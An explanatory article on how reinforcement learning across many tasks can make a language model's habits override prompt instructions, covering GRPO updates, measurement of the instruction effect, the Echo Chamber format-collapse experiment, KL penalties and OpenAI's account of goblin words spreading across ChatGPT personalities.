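# Loss of instruction-specific constraints in multi-task reinforcement learning

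## How one model is trained on many tasks, and how to tell that an instruction no longer works

Loss of instruction-specific constraints is a possible side effect of training one language model on many kinds of task. Developers want the same model to solve equations, write code, deal with customers and chat, and each task has its own rules about format, style and procedure. The loss occurs when the model carries a habit from one task into the others, and a prompt that asks for something different no longer has much effect on its output.

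Developers build such a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then trains it to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Policy, rollout and reward

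A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives output $y$ on prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete output that the model samples during training to be scored. Sampling is random, so rollouts for the same prompt, such as an equation to solve, can differ in length, formatting and correctness.

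The reward is a single number that scores each rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes it by comparing the final answer with a known one, running tests on code, or checking the output against a required structure. A pass usually scores 1 and a fail 0. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a primer for newcomers, describes this kind of training as moving probability among outputs that the model can already produce. Pass-or-fail scoring cannot promote an output that the model never samples, because that output never receives a reward. Similarly, a habit that grows during such training was probably present at the start, if only rarely.

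### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of turning rewards into changes in the model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model. The trainer takes one prompt, samples a group of rollouts for it and scores each. From each reward $r_i$ it subtracts the group's mean $\mu$, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how much the scores differ:

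$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of four attempts at one maths problem are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so each squared difference is 0.25. The average of the squares is also 0.25, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5.

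| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The model becomes more likely to produce A and B the next time it gets this prompt, and less likely to produce C and D. If only A had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and each failure's about −0.58. The model would have learned nothing from the group if all four had been right, because every reward would have equalled the mean.

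Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the contrast between the average right and the average wrong rollout. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split, and it is zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail. They also give the probability of such a unanimous group, $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts. On a prompt where the model succeeds 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 will be unanimous. So a rule that the model already obeys almost every time gets very little reinforcement, while the rest of training keeps changing the same parameters.

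Implementations of this method vary. The original, in *DeepSeekMath*, draws 64 outputs per question, limits how strongly one batch can push a token's probability, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report on an open model from NVIDIA, draw 16 outputs and drop the penalty. They also make only one update before drawing new outputs, which keeps the training strictly on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from outputs of its current version.

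The update gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If rollout A reached the right answer and set out its working in bullet points, the update makes the bullet points more likely along with the algebra, because it doesn't distinguish the tokens that led to the score from the rest.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into a formula. They call any measurable property of a prompt and its output a trait, and give each pair a trait score $s$, say 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies a pair's probability. The change in the average trait level $T$ is then the covariance of the two:

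$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection shifts the average of a characteristic in a population. (For properties of the model's internal state there is a second term, since the same text can acquire a different score after the update. A list in a text stays a list.)

Suppose the four rollouts above are the only possible answers, all equally likely, and both right ones contain lists. If the update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.1 and each wrong answer by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 55%, even though nobody rewarded lists. If one right answer and one wrong answer had contained lists, the covariance would have been zero. It is also zero when no answer contains a list, which is the earlier point about unsampled outputs. The formula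 shows how a habit can grow, but not whether a prompt can still switch it off.

### Task mixtures and their conventions

A task mixture is the set of task types, with their proportions, on which developers train one model. In one stage of training, Yang and colleagues use three task types: about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tasks in which the model calls software tools, and 15% tasks that require output in a fixed structure. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares mixed training with training separate models and combining them, uses a broader mixture. It contains 22,056 samples for maths, 19,169 for coding, 19,670 for science, 16,575 for following instructions (just under a fifth of the total), and 10,229 for agent work, in which the model operates tools over several steps.

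GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a proof is never compared with a reply to a customer. Training on one task can still affect the others, because each batch pools the updates from all its prompts and applies them to one model.

Each task also brings conventions of format, style or procedure that apply only in certain contexts. A maths prompt, for example, may require the final answer in a box, which is a bit of typesetting code that lets the checking program find it. The program ignores everything outside the box, so using headings, numbered steps or bullet points there doesn't lower the score.

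A business might use the same model for customer support. This business, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which is an instruction that precedes every conversation. Its chat window shows only plain text, so the operator forbids lists and asks for two short paragraphs. A boxed answer would confuse the customer. Real system prompts can be stricter. Yang and colleagues print a sample that tells the model to act as a customer-service agent, always follow a given policy, and make tool calls in an exact format with nothing after them.

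"No lists" is an instruction-specific constraint, which means it applies because it is in the prompt. A model that produces lists in most contexts, whether or not the user asked for them, has a dominant habit. The problem occurs when this habit leads the model to produce a list despite the instruction.

### Measuring whether an instruction still works

The obvious measure is compliance, the share of outputs that do what the prompt asked. It misses something. A model may do what the prompt asked because the prompt asked, or because it does that anyway. The instruction effect separates the two by subtraction:

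$$E = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{asked}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{not asked})$$

The loss under study is a fall in $E$ between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at different points in training. Consider a behaviour with these rates:

| Checkpoint | When asked | When not asked | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Later | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

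A team that tracks only compliance sees it rise from 90% to 95% and reports progress, even though the instruction has almost stopped mattering, because the unprompted rate has risen to 90%. The effect would also have dropped to 5 points if compliance had fallen to 25% while the unprompted rate stayed at 20%, but a compliance test would have caught that drop.

Once a model shows a behaviour 90% of the time unprompted, asking for it can add at most 10 points. Part of the fall in the table therefore comes from the subtraction itself, and doesn't show that the model ignores instructions about that behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is using lists, and the later model is told to leave them out. If it then writes list-free answers 15% of the time, against 10% unprompted, that instruction has an effect of 5 points and the support desk has a problem. If it writes them 90% of the time, the effect is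 80 points and the operator may never notice that anything changed. Each instruction has its own effect, and the one worth testing is usually the one that goes against the model's habit.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a measure on the same idea. They list principles for the model to follow in the system prompt, such as keeping organised and clean, and measure how far its answers to yes-or-no questions about its character shift from those it gives without any such principles. They steer both towards and away from each characteristic, because a model may be hard to steer or may start close to one end. If the model's behaviour is reduced to a single rate, their index becomes the subtraction above.

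Other designs measure the difference without an unprompted baseline. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) give a model the same question under two instructions, one to answer correctly and the other to pick a wrong option. Since the question is identical, they attribute any change in the response to the instruction. They mark both responses against the ordinary answer key, so a model that ignores the second instruction looks accurate, and that score alone would hide the failure.

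An instruction's effect equals its compliance rate when the model never shows the requested behavior unprompted. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told coding agents to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, chosen because no agent would write it spontaneously. Control runs without the instruction produced the comment in none of 1,669 functions. The compliance rate alone is not enough for lists, headings or a cheerful tone, because models may produce these without being told to.

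The instruction effect is different from "instruction sensitivity", which Choi (2026) uses in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* to mean how much a model's performance varies across paraphrases of one instruction. Low instruction sensitivity is good, since the wording of a request shouldn't matter, but a low instruction effect means that the request itself makes little difference.

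Measuring the loss requires four rates, one with and one without the instruction at each of two checkpoints, and each rate has sampling error. With 100 independent answers for each rate in the table, the standard error of the fall in $E$ is about 6 points. Sampling error could easily produce a drop of 5 points, but not one of 65. Much of the relevant research lacks at least one of the four rates, so it provides evidence about mechanisms that could cause the loss, which is weaker than evidence of the loss itself.

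### What could make the effect fall

Four mechanisms could reduce the instruction effect, and they can operate together. In selection, the model already has several ways of answering, and training makes one that goes along with high reward more common, as happened with the lists in the four-rollout example. Selection can occur with a single task. Spread occurs when two or more contexts share parameters, so that an update made on maths prompts also changes replies to customers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study a beneficial form of spread, asking whether good behaviour trained in some domains carries over to others. Conflict occurs when tasks trained at the same time push the same parameters in opposite directions, so that progress on one harms the other. Researchers call this harm interference. Catastrophic forgetting depends on the order of training. The model learns to obey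 a constraint in one stage, and a later stage that never tests the constraint overwrites the skill.

The model may also never have needed the instruction to earn its reward. If every maths prompt in training asks for a boxed answer, a policy that boxes its answer whenever it meets an equation scores as well as one that uses the instruction. *CAST* (2025) and *LangForce* (2026), both about robots that act on language commands, explain this in terms of information. A model benefits from using a command only where the command adds something about the right action that the rest of the input doesn't provide. Where the instruction adds nothing, its effect may be close to zero from the start, and a low reading late in training would look just like a loss. Telling the two apart requires a reading from an earlier checkpoint.

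## Three answer formats reduced to one: the Echo Chamber experiment

Selection is the easiest of the four mechanisms to study in isolation, because it can occur with a single task. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several formats, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that did not depend on format. In run after run, one format replaced the others.

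### The three formats

Most studies of reinforcement learning start from a published model whose pretraining data is secret, so it's hard to tell which habits the model already had. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. Nearly every model saw the same general mathematical text and code. The researchers then added sets of solved problems in varying amounts, sometimes repeating a set several times:

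| Dataset | Solved problems | Model that wrote the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function with a fixed name, which opens by repeating the question |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between special tags, then a boxed answer |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary language, then a boxed answer |

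The fixed function name and the tags let a program sort the outputs by format. It counted anything without either as natural language.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhao and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An answer in any format scored 1 if its final number was right and 0 otherwise. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each score with a second network's estimate, while GRPO compares it with the group's average.

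### Which format took over

One 150-million-parameter model had learned all three formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), it was writing almost only TinyGSM code, and its accuracy rose fastest during that epoch. Zhao and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each test question. The most common answer was right about 5% more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one right answer fell slightly towards the end, so the model had become more consistent and less varied.

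The format that a model used most at the start did not always prevail. Another small model had been trained on one pass through TinyGSM and four through OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format became dominant within the first epoch. This format was usually the most accurate for models of this size.

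Accuracy did not always determine which format took over, either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes, the starting shares stayed about the same and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over. Accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training. They call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

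The winner also changed with the size of the model, even when the pretraining data was identical:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Winner at 150 million parameters | Winner at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Natural language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Natural language |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

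In the first row, natural language was the larger model's rarest format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. So neither the starting shares nor the starting accuracies would have predicted the result. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in natural language.

Training also made small formatting details more uniform. A model previously trained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the repeated question, then settled on one kind. Python treats the two alike and the choice didn't affect the reward, so the change was a side effect of training, like the lists in the four-rollout example.

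The choice of algorithm made some difference. GRPO also converged on one format, but less smoothly. In one run the model seemed to be converging on natural language until it switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered. Expert iteration, which collects the model's correct answers and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, produced only a mild shift in format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each round of expert iteration restarts from the original pretrained model, so a small preference has less chance to compound.

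### The arithmetic of selection

A small calculation shows how quickly a modest advantage can build up. Suppose a model uses format A for 30% of its answers and format B for 70%, and that A is correct 60% of the time and B 50%. Each update multiplies a format's share by $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its success rate, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

In the first update, A's share becomes $0.30 \times e^{0.6} = 0.547$ and B's becomes $0.70 \times e^{0.5} = 1.154$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.701, gives A 32.1% and B 67.9%. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio between them, so after $n$ updates:

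$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{0.30}{0.70}\, e^{(0.6-0.5)\,n}$$

| Updates | Share of A | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 54% | 55.4% |
| 20 | 76% | 57.6% |
| 30 | 90% | 59.0% |
| 54 | 99% | 59.9% |

A reaches 99% when the ratio is 99 to 1, which takes $\ln(99 \times 7/3)/0.1$, or about 54 updates. With smaller steps, A would still dominate, but it would take proportionally longer. The model gains 7 percentage points of accuracy and almost stops using a format that worked half the time.

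Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, found a similar relationship in a more controlled setting. Their models had to determine whether a string of 50 symbols contained an even or odd number of minus ones. Some training examples gave only the answer, and others worked through the string step by step. When only a quarter of the examples were step-by-step, pretrained models gave short answers by default, which were no better than guesses, and scored about 50%. Reinforcement learning quickly raised this to 100% as step-by-step answers replaced the short ones.

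For a simplified version of the task, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of training rounds needed grows only with $\ln((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the long form's starting share. In the calculation above, A likewise needs $\ln((1-p)/p)/0.1$ updates to reach half of all answers, with $p$ as its own starting share. That is about 8 updates from 30% and 46 from 1%, so a habit can start very rare and still take over. They report the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, on mixtures of short and long maths solutions.

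### A reward that depends on the requested format

The calculation changes if some prompts name a format and the reward pays only for right answers in that format. On a prompt that names B, an answer in format A now always scores 0. Starting from the same shares:

| Prompt | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Result | Updates to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no format | 0.6 | 0.5 | A takes over | About 54 |
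| Names A | 0.6 | 0 | A takes over | About 9 |
| Names B | 0 | 0.5 | B takes over | About 8 |

The model still uses both formats, each when the prompt names it. By the 54th update, its use of B has fallen to about 1% when the prompt names no format, but is nearly 100% when the prompt names B. The instruction effect for B has risen from 0 to about 99 percentage points.

This assumes that the model can keep a separate pair of shares for each kind of prompt. If it has only one pair for all prompts, half of which name A and half B, the average success rates are 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B. After about 109 updates, the model uses A for nearly all prompts, and it earns almost no reward on those that name B. Rewarding obedience preserves both formats only if the model's choice of format can depend on the prompt.

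No prompt in the Echo Chamber experiment asked for a format. During pretraining the models saw questions followed by solutions, and the reward accepted any format. To measure a loss of instruction-following, we need to know how often a model uses a format when asked and when not asked, both before and after training. Zhao and colleagues report only the two rates for when the model wasn't asked. Their experiment is evidence that the models lost variety in their formats, through a mechanism that could also weaken the effect of instructions, but it doesn't show a model disobeying an instruction.

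### What the KL penalty does

Zhao and colleagues also tested a common way of limiting such changes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

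The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The trainer multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, $\beta$, and subtracts the result from the reward. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the model more for moving away from its original behavior.

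With $\beta$ at 0.001, the small model that had learned all three formats switched entirely to TinyGSM. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it still mostly used TinyGSM but gave some answers in natural language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and the share of questions it could solve in 64 attempts no longer fell. In other mixtures, removing the penalty gave much the same result as setting $\beta$ to 0.001.

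The effect at 0.01 is larger than simple arithmetic suggests. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from a standard result about the best policy under such a penalty. It gives each output a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the output's reward. If formats A and B are treated as two outputs with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio between them at the optimum is $(0.30/0.70)\,e^{0.1/\beta}$. This is the earlier formula with $1/\beta$ in place of the number of updates. A penalty of 0.01 therefore lets the model go as far as 100 unpenalised updates would take it, which gives A more than 99.9%. Holding A to 54% would take a $\beta$ of 0.1.

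The result changes if the model can also learn to tell right answers from wrong ones within each format. Every right answer then has a reward of 1, and the penalty preserves the starting ratio between answers with equal rewards, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. At the start, 18% of all outputs are right answers in format A ($0.30 \times 0.6$) and 35% are right answers in format B ($0.70 \times 0.5$). With a small $\beta$, the optimum removes nearly all the wrong answers and leaves A with 34% of outputs and B with 66%. The takeover in the first calculation therefore depends on the model choosing only between whole formats. Equal rewards may explain why some natural language survived in the experiment, since the model can solve many of the easier questions in either format.

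A penalty of 0.01 does not reliably work. Under GRPO, it failed to stop TinyGSM from taking over. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because their GRPO code adds the penalty to the training loss, while their PPO code subtracts it from the reward.

### Why one strategy tends to win

When two formats are equally successful, the simple update rule leaves their shares unchanged, but in real training the shares often change. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, under a pass-or-fail reward, every policy that gives only correct answers is equally good. The reward doesn't favor keeping two formats or dropping one, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

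d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe how a small lead then grows. The model samples the leading solution more often, so it receives more reinforcement, and the model samples it more often still. A rare solution soon stops appearing at all. With eight samples per question, the number that Zhao and colleagues used, a format with a 1% share is missing from about 92% of groups. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the blame on the objective itself, the attempt to maximise average reward, and treats KL penalties as a partial fix. The two explanations agree that collapse doesn't require a reward for uniformity.

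Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, extend the analysis from visible formats to what they call strategies. A strategy in their sense is a group of outputs whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. If the trainer reinforces output $y_j$ with advantage $A_j$, the probability of another output $y_i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y_i) \approx \eta\, A_j K_{ij}$$

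where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K_{ij}$ measures how far a parameter change that favours $y_j$ also favours $y_i$. When they compared correct answers to maths problems, outputs that used the same solution method had much higher values of $K$ than outputs that used different methods. Their mathematical definition therefore roughly matches the ordinary meaning of the word.

From this they derive an equation for an output's share $q_i$ within its strategy:

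$$\Delta q_i = \eta\, q_i\,(f_i - \bar f) + \text{noise}$$

Here $f_i$ is the output's fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of its group. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator dynamics, to describe how a type that reproduces faster than average spreads through a population. Each strategy also has a fitness, and the strategies compete in a similar way.

With small steps, the update in the worked example has the same form, but fitness here adds up the effects of training on every question in the dataset, so it differs from accuracy. A strategy can become more likely on one question because it works on others, and a correct but specialised method can lose probability to a more general one. This could let a less accurate format become dominant, as OpenMathInstruct1 did in the run with eight passes, though nobody has shown that this caused that result.

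Huang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the learning rate and output length, GRPO and two of its variants will with high probability concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. They also prove that a KL penalty of fixed strength cannot always prevent this, because a large enough difference in reward will outweigh it. Their third result is that any given level of accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so accuracy must eventually fall if training keeps reducing that number. In their experiments, accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, in both Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They attribute the exception on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, to its questions having only four possible answers.

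Their evidence also comes a little closer to the loss of an instruction. They found that distinct strategies became harder to elicit with prompts as training went on, whereas Echo Chamber showed only that the other formats stopped appearing. Still, the strategies were methods for solving a problem, not rules set for the answer.

To prevent this, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning. Before training, a separate model writes four short suggestions for each question, each naming a different method. During training, the model produces a group of answers for each suggestion, and a penalty compares how much each method's probability has grown since the start. The penalty holds back the methods whose probability has grown fastest and supports those that have fallen behind, without opposing growth that all four share.

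With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against 43.3% for the best alternative, a gap of about four of the 30 questions. On MATH-500, a larger test, the gain was 2.5 points. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty seems to be the important part. Mesh Learning preserves variety, but it doesn't train the model to use whichever strategy a prompt requests, because the model may consider a suggestion and reject it.

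### Whether larger models behave the same way

The models in Echo Chamber were tiny by current standards. Later experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters confirm that training can make one way of answering dominant, but the outcome is less uniform.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python in 65% of its answers to a maths test, though it couldn't run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 35% without. When they trained it with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right, the share of answers with code rose to more than 95%. The published version of the paper attributes this rise to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipping tends to favour outputs that were already common.

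With rewards for correct answers, by contrast, code became more common at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. After 150 steps, both formats were still common, with code in 237 of 500 answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, moved from code towards words, where it had been more accurate (62% correct, compared with 40% for code). Both results fit the idea that training favours the more successful format, as long as the success rates can change during training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also assign different strategies to different types of problem.

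d'Aliberti and colleagues found a more consistent loss when they counted distinct correct solutions to problems with many possible answers, such as colouring a graph. For Qwen2.5-3B, variety among correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and afterwards as few as 22. Their remedy stores one correct example of each solution that the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally, which improved both accuracy and variety. They also tested seven leading commercial and open models, and all of them concentrated heavily on one solution per problem. That part of the study has no measurements from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

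Other training stages can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage. In the version that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety in meaning among answers, and reinforcement learning restored a little. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. But the result depended on the task. On GSM8K, the problems used in Echo Chamber, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the version that answers directly. A team that finds a dominant habit in a finished model therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning caused it.

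Switching languages is closer to breaking a convention, since a question in Chinese usually calls for an answer in Chinese. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO on Chinese translations of GSM8K. The share of problems it could solve in both languages rose from 46% to 80%, but the gains came from reasoning in English about questions asked in Chinese. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which covers nine models and 11 languages, found that the effects of GRPO vary greatly with the model and the language, so one OLMo model's switch to English is a poor guide to what another model will do.

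## Creature words that spread from one ChatGPT personality to the others

In the Echo Chamber experiment, one format displaced the others on a single kind of prompt, but between late 2025 and spring 2026 a habit in ChatGPT spread from one kind of prompt to the rest. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style in one of the chatbot's optional personalities, and its models began to mention goblins and gremlins to users who had never chosen that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to that reward and provides direct evidence that it spread, both in a deployed product and during training. It doesn't measure whether any instruction lost its effect.

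### How OpenAI noticed

A ChatGPT personality is a ready-made system prompt that sets the tone of the answers. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

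The rise after GPT-5.4 was bigger, and staff and users noticed it. A second analysis found that creature words were especially common in conversations where the user had picked the "Nerdy" personality. Its prompt told the model to be a playful and wise mentor, to undercut pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The part OpenAI published doesn't mention goblins. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had only been copying an internet trend, the words would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

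### What the reward favoured

OpenAI had created a reward to encourage the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning. To find out whether this reward was responsible for the creature words, the investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the rollouts with creature words.

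Comparing rollouts for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might both prompt creature words and earn high scores. If creature words had no effect on the reward, outputs containing them would have scored higher in about half of the datasets by chance. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which they scored higher, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

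OpenAI's explanation is that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The reward may have been higher for the creature words themselves, or for playful writing, which often contained them. An investigator could tell which by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in a high-scoring answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

The habit would have grown whether the reward responded to the creature words themselves or to playfulness, because the update makes every token in a high-scoring rollout more likely. But if the reward responds to playfulness, a developer who removes goblins may get another playful tic in their place. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned up too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

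### How far the habit leaked

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing the second figure by the first shows how frequent the word was in each group, relative to the average across ChatGPT:

| Responses | Share of all responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 times |
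| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 times |

Creature words had spread to other conversations, but mentions per response were still about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere (26.7 divided by 0.34). The prompt may not explain the whole gap, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask about different things, including games and stories with goblins in them.

OpenAI's measurements during training avoid that problem. The company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the Nerdy prompt. It applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. This is the best evidence that training in one context changed behaviour in others.

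Equal relative growth leaves a large gap in place. Suppose the word appears in 0.78% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% without it, and both rates double:

| | With the Nerdy prompt | Without it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.78% | 0.01% | 78 | 0.77 points |
| After | 1.56% | 0.02% | 78 | 1.54 points |

The difference in the last column is calculated like the instruction effect, but with the Nerdy prompt in place of an explicit request. This difference doubles, so by that measure the prompt's effect grew, even though mentions of goblins also doubled for users without the prompt. A convention can therefore spread beyond its original context while the associated prompt remains as influential or becomes more so.

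Training on Nerdy prompts would produce this pattern if it raised the logit for "goblin" by similar amounts in every context. A logit is the score a language model computes for a possible next token. The model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Adding $c$ to a rare token's logit therefore multiplies its probability by about $e^c$ in any context. An increase of 0.69 roughly doubles the probability, whether it started at one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The probability of "goblin" would then grow by about the same factor in every context, from different starting levels. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI's account covers the models' outputs and not their parameters.

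### The loop through training data

OpenAI thinks later training strengthened the habit. Some of the playful rollouts that earned high rewards contained creature words, so these words became more common in new rollouts. OpenAI then used model-written rollouts as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use them. Preference data, in which a trainer marks one answer as better than another, can pass on a verbal habit in the same way.

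Supervised fine-tuning can spread a tic more easily than GRPO, because it makes a word in the example answers more likely whether or not the word tends to go with higher scores. It also isn't limited to the prompts where the reward applied. If a developer pairs an ordinary prompt with an answer that mentions a goblin, the model learns directly to mention goblins on ordinary prompts.

Such a loop compounds from one model to the next. If each model used a word twice as often as the model whose outputs it was trained on, the word would be 32 times as frequent after five generations.

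A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", so the data needed for the loop was present. How much the loop contributed is unclear, because OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without those examples. The direct spread seen during reinforcement learning could account for part of the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, so by then the habit no longer depended on that personality.

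### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The figures above suggest that total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if everyone who used Nerdy had moved to other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate for those personalities. Retiring a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, though, so the mentions that had spread to other conversations would have continued.

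To prevent the habit in future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. A word filter can only catch tics that someone has already noticed, and it may discard legitimate examples, as it would have done with the frogs.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tested the model in Codex, they immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI then added a line to Codex's system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the line after the release. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI has since published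 a command that launches Codex without the line.

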